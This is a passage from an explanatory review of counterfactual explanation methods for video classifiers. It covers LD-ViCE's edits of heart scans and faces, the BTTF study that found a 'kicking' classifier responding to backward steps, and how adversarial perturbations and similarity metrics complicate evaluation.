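The researchers also recommend using real videos from the collection the detector will check to set its threshold for calling a video fake. In tests across benchmarks, this brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but the share of generated clips that the ReStraV classifier caught fell from 39% to 22%. The share caught by the WaveRep classifier fell only from 95% to 93%.

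## Guided generation: heart scans and faces edited to change a prediction

In the tests described so far, researchers edited a feature they already suspected, such as a watermark or a still mouth. For a counterfactual explanation, the tester instead chooses a target prediction, such as "happy" for a clip the classifier labels "angry", and uses a generator to search for a change to the video that produces that prediction.

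*Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (Kanehira, Takemoto and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method for explaining why a video classifier chose one action over another without generating any footage. It trains a second network to select a region that follows part of the scene through the clip and pair it with an attribute from a list. For example, the network might mark a box around the pole to explain why a clip shows a pole vault and not a long jump. Masking the selected regions lowered the probability of the predicted action in 89% of cases on a sports dataset, compared with 76% for masking the centre of the frame. But the method can only point to things already in the clip, so it can't show what would have to be added for the classifier to predict a long jump.

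In *D'ARTAGNAN*, Reynaud, Vlontzos and colleagues (2022) generated ultrasound videos to show how a patient's heart scan would look with a different ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They trained a generator to reproduce the original scan and to make a version with another ejection fraction. A second network estimated the new version's ejection fraction, and a third classified it as real or generated. For each test scan, they made 100 versions and kept the one whose estimated ejection fraction was closest to the target, but the average error was still 15.7 percentage points.

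Reynaud, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Conditioned Cascaded Video Diffusion Models for Precise Echocardiogram Synthesis*, switched to diffusion models and cut the error to 3.77 points, even though they chose the best of only three versions. Three clinicians who judged clips from a simpler version of the system could tell real scans from generated ones only 54% of the time. This is good evidence of realism, but the system was not designed to explain the network that estimates ejection fraction, which it used only to choose among finished videos.

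### How LD-ViCE steers a generator

*LD-ViCE* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the model being explained influence every step of the generation. It uses CogVideoX, a diffusion model that normally makes videos from written descriptions. An encoder first compresses the frames into a much smaller grid of numbers. The diffusion network works on this grid, and a decoder turns the result back into frames. In training, the network learns to predict the random noise added to compressed videos, so that it can later remove noise step by step.

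LD-ViCE starts from a real clip and adds noise to it:

noisy clip = √a × compressed clip + √(1 − a) × random noise

Here a is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. Because part of the original remains, the result still shows the same face or heart, but the noise leaves the generator room to change details. LD-ViCE then repeats four steps, 15 times in the main experiments:

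1. The diffusion network predicts the noise. This gives a slightly cleaner clip and a rough estimate of the fully clean one.
2. The decoder turns the clean estimate into ordinary frames.
3. The target model makes a prediction from these frames, and LD-ViCE measures how far it is from the requested one.
4. LD-ViCE calculates the gradient of this error, which gives the effect on the error of a small change to each number in the clean estimate. It then shifts the slightly cleaner clip in the direction that reduces the error.

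The shift in the last step is

new clip = slightly cleaner clip − √((1 − a) ÷ a) × λ × gradient

where a now describes the noise left at that step, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The square root makes the shift larger while the clip is still noisy.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, criticise existing methods for needing a classifier that works reliably on noisy images, which most don't. LD-ViCE decodes a clean estimate, so it can use an ordinary classifier, although the first estimates may still be blurry. The method needs gradients from inside the classifier, so it wouldn't work on a commercial service that returns only labels, even though Varshney and colleagues call their target models black boxes.

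The snow-heavy skiing classifier, whose score is 2 × snow + 1 × turning motion − 1.5, shows why the gradient is informative. Suppose a compressed clip consists of only two numbers, one for snow and one for turning motion, and both start at 1. Each editing step toward "not skiing" subtracts 0.1 times the gradient of the score, which lowers snow by 0.2 and motion by 0.1. After three steps the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.5 = 0, so the label changes. The edit has removed 60% of the snow but only 30% of the motion. For the motion-heavy classifier, the percentages are reversed.

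If a classifier doesn't use a feature, the gradient for that feature is zero, so the guidance doesn't change it. The generator may still change it, because denoising makes every clip more like the videos the generator was trained on.

To remove such changes, LD-ViCE denoises the same noisy clip a second time without the gradient, using the same random seed. It then compares the two results pixel by pixel:

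difference = |guided pixel − unguided pixel|, added up over the three colours

The final video uses the guided pixel where the difference is above a threshold and the original clip's pixel everywhere else. The unguided clip is a control edit. However, the mask also deletes guided changes that are too small to reach the threshold, even if the classifier responds to them.

### Heart scans

The first test used 1,288 scans from EchoNet-Dynamic, a public collection of heart ultrasound videos. The target model estimates ejection fraction, so it returns a number instead of a label. If its estimate was at least 50%, Varshney and colleagues requested an edit that would lower it to 35%, which indicates a weak heart. Otherwise, they requested an edit that would raise it to 60%.

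In the table, R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the targets and equals 1 if every video reaches its target. SSIM measures similarity to the original video and equals 1 for an exact copy.

| Method | Average error (points) | R² | SSIM | Time per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'ARTAGNAN (2022) | 15.7 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 1 s |
| Diffusion, two stages (2023) | 4.81 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 146 s |
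| Diffusion, four stages (2023) | 3.77 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 279 s |
| LD-ViCE | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 7 s |
| LD-ViCE with masking | 3.07 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 8 s |

The comparison favours LD-ViCE because it had only two targets, both fairly ordinary values, while the 2023 system had to reach random targets between 15% and 85%. LD-ViCE also adjusts each video using the network that later scores it, so its error should be very small if the search works. The times aren't directly comparable, because the two diffusion systems from 2023 made 64 frames per video and LD-ViCE made 16.

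In the table, LD-ViCE with masking has a smaller average error than the four-stage system but a lower R², because the two systems were tested on different targets. LD-ViCE's two targets, 25 points apart, vary less than the four-stage system's random targets across a 70-point range, so the same error lowers R² more. The masked version's lower R² contradicts Varshney and colleagues' statement that every version of LD-ViCE beats the earlier methods on that measure.

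CogVideoX's encoder was not trained on medical videos, and it removes fine detail when it compresses a scan. Compressing real scans without editing them made the target model's estimates less accurate, so some of the change in an edited scan's estimate may come from lost detail rather than from the edit.

These results show that LD-ViCE can change the estimate, but they don't show which feature the estimate depends on. If the ventricle contracts less in the edited video, the video is a true counterfactual. If the contraction stays the same and only the image texture changes, either the target model relies on a shortcut or the edit is an adversarial perturbation. In 2022, Reynaud and colleagues used a separate network to track the ventricle's area from frame to frame in an example scan, which shows the contraction directly. The same measurement on LD-ViCE's edited scans would help distinguish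 these cases. Varshney and colleagues say that experts still need to check the edits for clinical plausibility.

### Faces

The second test used 7,847 clips from FERV39k, a dataset of facial expressions with seven emotion labels. For each clip, Varshney and colleagues picked one of the six labels that the classifier had not predicted and asked LD-ViCE to produce it. Without masking, it succeeded almost every time. The effect of masking depended on the threshold:

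| Threshold | Edits that gave the requested label | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.84 |
| 0.03 | 99% | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.91 |
| 0.07 | 90% | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 79% | 0.95 |

Varshney and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.10 because it preserved the most of the original picture. At that threshold, about a fifth of the edits no longer produced the requested label, so their success had depended at least partly on changes that the mask removed. Many tiny changes across a face could be an adversarial perturbation, but they could also be meaningful, such as a slight reddening of the skin. Mixing edited and original pixels may also disturb the classifier. The edits that still work after masking are better evidence because a viewer has a chance of seeing what changed.

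The changes mostly match what people associate with each emotion. Edits towards "happy" raise the cheeks and the corners of the mouth, and edits towards "angry" draw the brows together. Edits towards "sad" lower the corners of the mouth and redden the skin around the eyes and nose. In one example without masking, the area around a microphone also changed. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to leftover noise from the diffusion process, and masking reduced it. Their explanation is probably right, but a mask that hides small changes could also hide a weak dependence on microphones, which would be spurious features for an emotion classifier.

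The face test therefore produced convincing edits but did not identify a spurious feature. It also doesn't show which part of each edit changed the prediction. An edit that moves the brows, eyes and mouth together can't show whether moving the mouth alone would have been enough to change it. Delzer and Bender recommend several different counterfactuals for each example, ideally with only one concept changed in each.

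### Bending and pouring

The third test came closest to finding a shortcut. Varshney and colleagues applied LD-ViCE to a classifier trained on Something-Something V2, the dataset of hand actions. They examined a few examples and did not measure a success rate. They tried to change the classifier's prediction from "bending something so that it deforms" to "bending something until it breaks", and from "pouring something into something" to "pouring something into something until it overflows".

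The classifier often gave the requested label with high confidence, although the videos did not clearly show the requested event. In the pouring examples, the container looked fuller but nothing spilled. In the bending examples, the object changed where the hands held it, and one straw seemed to break in the middle, but the edits did not reliably produce a clear break.

Varshney and colleagues suggest that the edits may exploit biases in the dataset or cues from the background. A full container could be such a cue, since containers fill up before they overflow. But CogVideoX may just be bad at drawing spilled water, or the edits may contain adversarial perturbations. Unlike Wang and colleagues, who found a "kicking" classifier that responded to stepping backward, Varshney and colleagues don't name a specific feature. They could test whether the classifier relies on a full container by changing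 only the water level in many pouring clips and counting how often the label changed to "overflows".

### Whose idea of "happy"?

Each edit also starts with a text prompt that names the requested label. For a face, the prompt might describe a happy expression in a social setting. CogVideoX has learned to depict "happy" in particular ways, and for the main experiments Varshney and colleagues trained it further on captions that contained the dataset's labels. If it adds a broad smile, the classifier may change its label even though the smile reveals more about the generator than about the classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which describes a related method for still images, warns that social biases in the generator may carry over into the explanations and make them misleading.

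Varshney and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier methods that rely on text and use the target model only to evaluate the finished video. They use the gradient to tie each step to the model's response. They also kept the weight of the text low and repeated the experiments with an empty prompt, with a generator that had no extra training on the dataset, and with both changes.

| Version of LD-ViCE, without masking | Heart scans: average error | Faces: requested label |
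|---|---|---|
| Prompt and extra training | 0.29 | 100% |
| Prompt only | 0.28 | 100% |
| Extra training only | 0.29 | 100% |
| Neither | 0.29 | 100% |

LD-ViCE can evidently change a prediction without relying on the prompt. The last row is the strongest evidence. That generator wasn't given the name of the requested emotion or trained on the dataset's labels, so the gradient must have supplied the direction of the change.

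But the table measures only whether the prediction changed, and an adversarial perturbation could also change it every time. Versions with and without the prompt might reach the same label through different edits. The researchers could check this by comparing the edits, for example by measuring how often both versions change the same part of the face. They also didn't report a run with the prompt and no gradient, which would show how many labels the prompt can change by itself. For now, edits made with an empty prompt are safer to use as explanations.

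Even with an empty prompt, the generator's training limits the edits it is likely to make. If smiling mouths and raised cheeks nearly always occur together in its training videos, it will tend to change both, even if the classifier responds only to the mouth. A simulator, like the one used to vary skin tone, can move the mouth alone, but the tester has to choose the feature in advance.

### Attributes that depend on each other

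Sometimes an edit should change several attributes together. In *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation*, Spyrou and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence others. In their graph for faces, age and gender each affect beards and baldness, but a beard has no effect on age or gender. An edit that turns a bearded man into a woman should therefore also remove the beard, while an edit that removes only the beard should leave the man's age and gender unchanged.

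A language model applies these rules to a written description of the clip. In its worked examples, changing "He is young" to old gives "He is old, he has a beard, he is bald". This treats a tendency as a certainty, since many old men are neither bearded nor bald. An existing video editor then edits the clip to match the new description, and a model that accepts images suggests better wording if the edited clip lacks the requested change.

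Whether the dependent attributes should change depends on the question. A tester who wants to know how a classifier's predictions would differ for an older man can let his hair change with his age. If the question is whether the classifier responds to wrinkles, the hair has to stay the same, because otherwise a changed prediction might be due to baldness.

Holding the other attributes fixed can require unusual combinations, such as a woman with a beard, which generators tend not to produce. Spyrou and colleagues tested beard edits on 67 clips of faces, using three video editors. With the editor TokenFlow, the beard came out as requested in 38.8% of the clips at first, in 42.6% after the wording was improved, and in 76.1% when the instructions also told the model to leave age and gender out of the description. The word "woman" apparently made the generator less likely to draw a beard, which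 is evidence that a prompt can bring in associations the tester did not ask for.

However, leaving out the word could let the generator turn the woman into a man. The reported success rates wouldn't reveal this, because they cover only the attribute each edit was meant to change. The study's text-based measure of unwanted changes wouldn't reveal it either, because it deliberately ignores age, gender, beards and baldness. Spyrou and colleagues also don't use a target classifier to guide the edits, so their method edits a chosen feature without finding out which feature a classifier uses.

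### Checking an edit with other classifiers

Other classifiers can help to identify what an edit changed. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, developed this idea for still images. They use one classifier's gradient to make an edit that lowers its score, then give the edited image to classifiers for other attributes. For each of these they calculate

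relative change = change in the other classifier's score ÷ change in the first classifier's score

Suppose an edit lowers the score for "pointy nose" from 0.9 to 0.3 and the score for "arched eyebrows" from 0.8 to 0.5. The relative change is −0.3 ÷ −0.6 = 0.5, so the edit probably altered something that both classifiers use. A value near 0 means the second classifier's score hardly changed, and a negative value means it moved in the opposite direction. The baseline for both changes is a version of the original that has gone through the same compression, so damage from compression shouldn't count as part of the edit.

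Cohen and colleagues edited faces to change a classifier's score for "pointy nose" and found that another classifier's score for "arched eyebrows" moved in the same direction, which they think is probably due to a spurious correlation. The edits also affected the score for "smiling", although "smiling" and "pointy nose" were only weakly related in the training data. "Male" and "big nose" often occurred together in the labels, but edits for one had little effect on the score for the other, so the classifiers evidently made little use of that correlation.

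To check the method, the researchers built a faulty "smiling" classifier by adding 0.3 times the "arched eyebrows" score to the normal smiling score. In their example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows were visibly different in the edited face.

They also tested classifiers that separate waterbirds from land birds, trained on pictures where the background usually matched the bird. After editing, the relative change in a separate water classifier's output was 0.35 for an ordinary bird classifier and 0.25 for one trained to do well on every combination of bird and background. On pictures with mismatched backgrounds, the ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.69 and the second had 0.92. A third classifier, trained with another method, had a relative change of 0.42 and an AUC of 0.65. The relative change therefore increased with background bias, though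 only across three classifiers.

The other classifiers can also rely on shortcuts. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both lower their scores when they detect a beach. An edit that adds a beach would change both scores, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the cow classifier responds to chickens. Cohen and colleagues' face classifiers share one network and differ only in the final layer, so a meaningless change that disturbs the shared part could alter several scores together. Classifiers trained separately on different data would give more independent evidence.

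The same check could help with LD-ViCE's edited faces. If a second emotion classifier, trained on other videos, also changes its label to "happy", the person in the edited clip probably looks happy. If a place-recognition network changes its output, the edit has probably altered the background, and the tester can swap backgrounds in many clips to see whether the target model depends on them. If only the target model changes its prediction, the edit may be an adversarial perturbation, or it may involve a feature that the other classifiers can't detect.

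## A "kicking" classifier that responded to stepping backward

To find out what makes an action classifier predict "kicking", Wang and colleagues used a video generator to search for changes to existing clips that would produce that label. The search worked, but in each new video somebody stepped backward and nobody kicked. The researchers then looked through the training data and found many "kicking" clips in which one person kicks while another moves back to dodge. They concluded that the classifier mistakes the dodge for the kick.

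Most known shortcuts in action classifiers involve static cues such as scenery or equipment, but a backward step is a movement. A classifier that relies on this step could still predict "kicking" when a tester changes the background and stop predicting it when the tester freezes the clip, as a sound classifier should. Tests that swap backgrounds or freeze clips would therefore tend to miss the shortcut.

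### Searching for the right noise

The method, Back To The Feature (BTTF), uses Wan-I2V, an image-to-video diffusion model that takes one picture and generates frames that could follow it. The picture is the first frame of the original clip, so every new video starts with the same people in the same place. The rest of the video depends on the random noise the model starts from. Wan-I2V adds no further randomness as it removes the noise, so the same picture and noise always give the same video. BTTF therefore only has to find suitable noise to produce a counterfactual video.

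It does this in two stages and leaves the weights of both the generator and the classifier alone. The first stage looks for noise that roughly reproduces the original clip. It minimises

inversion loss = |generated clip − original clip|, added up over the numbers in the compressed clips

The generator takes only one denoising step at this stage, so the match is approximate, but it gives the second stage a starting point near the original.

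The second stage adjusts the same noise until the classifier gives the target label. It minimises

counterfactual loss = −log(probability of the target label) + 100,000 × style loss

The first term is 4.6 when the classifier gives "kicking" a probability of 1%, and 0.02 when the probability is 98%. The style loss is there to stop the picture from degrading. For each frame, it multiplies the red, green and blue values at every pixel in all nine pairs, adds up each product over the frame, and compares the nine totals with those of the original:

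style loss = average over frames of (sum of the nine squared differences ÷ 9)

These totals don't depend on where a colour appears, so the penalty allows people to move. A red ball can roll across a white floor without raising the loss, but turning the ball green would raise it.

In the second stage, the generator starts with one denoising step and works up to 15, with 100 updates of the noise at each number of steps. More steps give a better video, but the gradient tends to shrink as it passes back through them. The gradual increase also takes only 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 12,000 denoising steps, compared with 22,500 if all 1,500 updates used 15.

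Wan-I2V takes a text prompt as well as an image. Each dataset had a fixed prompt that named no class, which for one dataset was "This is a synthetic video". The prompt therefore could not have steered the edit toward the target label, as it could have in LD-ViCE's main experiments, where it named that label.

LD-ViCE also starts from a partly noised clip. Wang and colleagues argue that this works better for changing texture than for changing movement, because a diffusion model determines a video's large-scale structure while the video is still very noisy. BTTF therefore starts from pure noise.

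### Five criteria and three classifiers

Wang and colleagues list five criteria for a good counterfactual video and connect each to a part of the method.

| Criterion | Requirement | Part of BTTF meant to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The classifier gives the target label | First term of the counterfactual loss |
| Proximity | The edit is small and preserves the person and the scene | Inversion stage |
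| Actionability | A person could plausibly make the change | Search through the generator, not over single pixels |
| Realism | The video looks like real footage | Original first frame and style loss |
| Spatiotemporal consistency | Movement is smooth and physically plausible | Generator's training on real video |

The table below compares three trained classifiers of the same design, Video Swin Transformer. The last column gives each classifier's accuracy when an attacker may change the pixels slightly.

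| Task | Dataset | Labels | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of movement | Shape-Moving | 4 | 100.0% | 28.8% |
| Emotion | MEAD | 8 | 98.9% | 0% |
| Action | NTU RGB+D | 60 | 54.2% | 35.8% |

Shape-Moving consists of 64,000 synthetic clips in which one object moves up, down, left or right. The researchers designed it so that no single frame reveals the direction. In their examples, BTTF changed a downward movement to each of the other three directions.

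MEAD contains videos of talking faces. BTTF changed a neutral face into one that the classifier labelled "fear", "contempt" or "disgust", and the expressions look appropriate for those labels. Wang and colleagues split the MEAD clips at random, so the same faces probably appear in both the training and test sets, which would make 98.9% easier to reach.

The kicking clips come from the third dataset. *NTU RGB+D* (Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes 56,880 indoor clips of 40 people, filmed from three angles at once. Eleven of the 60 actions involve two people. In the examples from this dataset, BTTF changed the label of a clip of a person waving to "taking a selfie", "pointing to something" and "staggering", each with a plausible movement.

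Wang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. To change "salute" into "cheer up", the full method made the person raise both arms while standing in place. Without the inversion stage, the person stepped to the right before raising both arms. The classifier gave both videos a probability of 0.98, so the sideways step was unnecessary. Without the style loss, the picture degraded badly. These are single examples, so they illustrate what each part does but don't measure how often it matters.

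The supplement compares BTTF on Shape-Moving with three versions of classifier guidance, the approach behind many methods for still images. The best version changed the label every time, while BTTF changed it in 97% of cases, and the two preserved the original frames about equally well. BTTF did clearly better on FVD (250 against 682), which measures how much the statistics of two sets of videos differ.

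None of these figures measures whether the object moved in the requested direction. Software could easily track a single object and count how often it did. That would be the most useful test of BTTF, because Shape-Moving is the only dataset where the correct edit is known exactly.

### Meaningless noise gets better scores

The researchers found no other public method for making counterfactual videos, so they compared BTTF with an adversarial attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the target label more likely, and repeats this while keeping the total change within a budget. The result is an adversarial perturbation. For the emotion classifier, the scores were:

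| Measure | Better if | PGD | BTTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (share of edits that give the target label) | higher | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SSIM (similarity of frames) | higher | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| LPIPS (difference between frames, judged by a network) | lower | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| FID (difference between sets of frames) | lower | 0.68 | 19.03 |
| FVD (difference between sets of videos) | lower | 0.53 | 275.44 |

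PGD scores best on every measure, but its edits look like faint noise and don't show a viewer why the label changed, while BTTF's edits show a face changing its expression.

The similarity measures give higher scores to edits that change less. An unedited copy of the video would score perfectly on the last four measures and fail only on flip rate. PGD flips the label while leaving the video almost unchanged, so no meaningful edit can compete with it, since even raising the corners of a mouth has to change more pixels.

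In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, because both are inputs close to the original that receive a different label. The difference is that a person can describe what changed in a counterfactual explanation but not in an adversarial example, and pixel distance doesn't measure this.

A realistic generator only partly helps. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, warn that a classifier's output can vary erratically even among realistic images, so the smallest realistic edit that flips the label may rely on one of these irregularities. They value a rough picture that correctly reveals the feature over a beautiful one that doesn't. They train a smoother copy of the classifier and use its gradients to make the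 search less likely to follow a local irregularity.

*Looking in the mirror* (2025) tries to repair the measurements by slightly blurring each edited image and running the classifier again. It calls the result denoised validity. Blurring destroys fine adversarial noise but leaves visible changes in place, so a large drop in the flip rate suggests that the edits were adversarial. The check would take little compute to run on BTTF's videos, and a slight blur wouldn't hide a backward step.

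*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) keeps the formulas for FID and LPIPS but computes them from the features of a network that resists adversarial attacks. The standard versions can be insensitive to the directions that adversarial edits exploit.

*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a method for explaining deepfake detectors, instead treats similarity as having an optimum, because a perfect score means that nothing was edited and a very poor one means that the edit destroyed the image. It therefore varies the strength of each method and compares how much they change the prediction at the same FID. This is fairer than comparing single settings, since any method can look better on one measure by editing more or less aggressively, but it doesn't establish that the change is meaningful. To test this, people could watch the edited videos without seeing the target label and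 describe what happens. They would presumably describe a step in the kicking videos.

### Why the action classifier learned to resist attacks

Wang and colleagues trained the action classifier partly on clips altered to fool it, a procedure called adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) explains the benefit for still images. Imperceptible changes are enough to alter an ordinary classifier's prediction, so a search over pixels need not produce a visible change. The paper therefore treats resistance to adversarial attacks as a requirement for counterfactuals made directly from pixels. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) likewise reports that attacks produce imperceptible noise on ordinary classifiers but meaningful changes on robust ones.

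Robust training helped less for video. Even with the robust action classifier, PGD produced meaningless noise and had better similarity scores than BTTF. The attack in the accuracy table also reduced that classifier's accuracy from 54.2% to 35.8%, a loss of about a third of its correct answers. The training makes it less likely that hidden noise produced the "kicking" labels, but doesn't rule it out.

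Adversarial training may also have encouraged the shortcut. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did. A small example shows why. Suppose that a kick and a backward step always occur together in the training clips and that each has the value 1 when present:

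- Classifier A: score = 2 × kick
- Classifier B: score = 1 × kick + 1 × step

A and B both give such a clip a score of 2. Suppose an attacker can move the two values by a total distance of 1. The attacker can lower A's score by 2 by changing only the kick value. B's score depends on both values, so the attacker has to split the change between them and can lower the score by at most √2, or about 1.4. Training against this kind of attack therefore favours B, which uses the spurious feature.

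The result depends on the type of attack. If the attacker can instead change each value by up to 1, both scores can fall by 2, so neither classifier has an advantage. In Moayeri and colleagues' calculations, training against this second type of attack increased reliance on spurious features only when those features were larger in scale than the genuine ones. Wang and colleagues measured robustness with the first type. If they also trained with it, the procedure that made the explanations readable could have strengthened the classifier's reliance on backward steps.

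*Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) finds that robust classifiers also learn to ignore some meaningful features, which may help explain the low accuracy on actions. Training the same network on NTU RGB+D without attacks would show how much robust training lowered accuracy and whether the ordinary version also responds to backward steps.

### Does the classifier really respond to the step?

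Wang and colleagues write that the "kicking" videos consistently showed a backward step, but they don't give the number of videos. If there were ten and all showed a step, the true share could still plausibly be as low as 74%. They also don't report the accuracy for "kicking" alone. The overall accuracy of 54.2% is far above the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 labels, but the classifier may recognise some actions nearly every time and others hardly ever.

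Dodging is correlated with the "kicking" label in the training clips, which is a convincing reason why the classifier would learn the shortcut. But the correlation doesn't show that the classifier uses dodging. The evidence for that comes from the generated videos, so the finding depends on how one explains them.

The generator may produce a step back more easily than a kick, because a kick is faster and changes the shape of the body more. Generators of this type often produce videos with too little movement, which *Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) attributes to later frames drawing too heavily on the first one. Weakening that influence raised a movement score from 48.7 to 54.5 for Wan 2.1 and from 51.7 to 64.8 for Wan 2.2. Wang and colleagues had also fine-tuned their generator on the same clips as the classifier, so it had learned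 from many examples of people dodging.

The label also makes a correct edit difficult. Nanyang Technological University's *Action Recognition Datasets* lists "kicking" among the two-person actions, and *NTURGB D*, a list of the labels on GitHub, gives it the fuller name "kicking other person". If the original clip starts with one person, a correct edit would have to add a second. That is harder to generate, and the second person's clothes would change the mix of colours and raise the style loss. Making the only person step back largely avoids both problems and still shows half of the usual scene, the reaction of the person being kicked.

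These explanations account for the missing kick, but they don't explain why the classifier labelled the videos "kicking" without one. Even if the generator couldn't draw a kick, a classifier that required one should not have given them that label. Either the backward step or something else in the videos was enough.

The step could still be incidental, like the sideways step before "cheering", which the classifier didn't need. Wang and colleagues set the number of inversion updates by hand, from 0 to 40, and advise using fewer when the original and target actions are very different. A change from a one-person action to "kicking" would therefore tend to follow the original clip less closely, which leaves more room for unnecessary movement. But an accidental step should not go backward every time. Counting backward steps in videos made for other target labels would test this. If they are just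 as common there, the generator probably produces them regardless of the target.

The most direct check is missing. It would show the classifier real clips of people who only step back. A full version needs three kinds of clip:

| Real clip | Prediction if only the kick matters | Prediction if only the step matters | Prediction if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person kicks, the other steps back | kicking | kicking | kicking |
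| One person kicks, the other stands still | kicking | another label | kicking |
| Somebody steps back, nobody kicks | another label | kicking | kicking |

BTTF's videos correspond to the last row, so they can't distinguish the last two columns. A classifier that accepts either cue would still recognise kicks but would also raise false alarms. Clips of people stepping forward or sideways would serve as controls, in case any sudden step produces the label.

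A quick first test would require no filming. The dataset already has separate labels for "staggering", "walking apart from each other" and "pushing other person", and people presumably move backward in some of these clips. The test would measure how often the classifier labels those clips "kicking". The classifier had to learn to tell these actions from kicks, which suggests that the shortcut is narrower than "moving backward". The classifier may respond to a quick hop away from somebody, for example.

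Software could supply the missing combinations. *MotionV2V* (2026) edits the paths along which things move in a video, and is trained on pairs of videos with the same content but different motion. A tester could use it to hold the second person still in a real kicking clip while leaving the kick unchanged. A tester could also generate a kick and a step back from the same first frame, as Poppi and colleagues do to make clips of different actions. They discard the real clip and compare only generated ones. In the classifier test, both videos would then contain traces of the generator, so those traces couldn't easily explain a difference in the label.

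### Shortcuts that a fixed first frame hides

BTTF keeps the original first frame, and the rest of the video has to follow from it. The room, the clothes and the number of people at the start therefore stay the same, and the style loss discourages large changes of colour later on. As a result, the method can reveal shortcuts based on movement but hardly any based on background, roughly the reverse of a test that swaps the background behind the same person.

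For a skier turning on snow, BTTF could make the skier stand still but couldn't remove the snow. That edit changes the label from the skiing classifier that relies mostly on motion, but not from the one that relies mostly on snow. A failed search would then hint that the classifier relies on something in the first frame. A study that reports only successful edits would leave out this evidence.

Background shortcuts are less likely in NTU RGB+D. Shahroudy and colleagues asked each person to perform each action twice, so a particular face or shirt is a poor predictor of the label. But the number of people separates the 11 two-person actions from the other 49 and is usually visible from the start. BTTF can't easily test whether the classifier uses it.

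Vasu and colleagues also distinguish spurious appearance from spurious motion, such as a generic sweep of the hand that accompanies many actions. Their separate masks for pixels and frames could help check for both kinds of cue in a kicking clip. However, the separation works best for classifiers that name the action and the object separately. For a classifier with a single list of labels, like this one, they have to use optical flow to guide the choice of frames. Since a kick and a dodge happen at almost the same time, the same frames would contain both.

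### Two hours for four seconds

Generating one four-second counterfactual video takes about two hours on an Nvidia A100 AI processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a hundred videos would take more than eight days. The generator also needs fine-tuning for each new kind of footage, and someone has to adjust the settings. Running a classifier on a hundred real clips takes far less computing time, which is another reason to test any feature that BTTF suggests on ordinary footage.

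The kicking paper appeared at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, in 2026, but no published study appears to have repeated its experiment by December of that year. The closest progress is in still images. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slow search with a single calculated edit to one feature at a time, which it reports is up to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier methods. It ranks features by how many edits both flip the classifier's prediction and demonstrably change the intended feature.

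In one test, a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on railway tracks, with 40 such flips. A person marked the tracks as spurious, and the researchers retrained the classifier with the edited images. Its average accuracy across pictures with and without tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

The same treatment for the kicking classifier would add correctly labeled clips of people stepping back without a kick and of kicks that nobody dodges. Using real clips would keep the generator's artifacts out of the training data.
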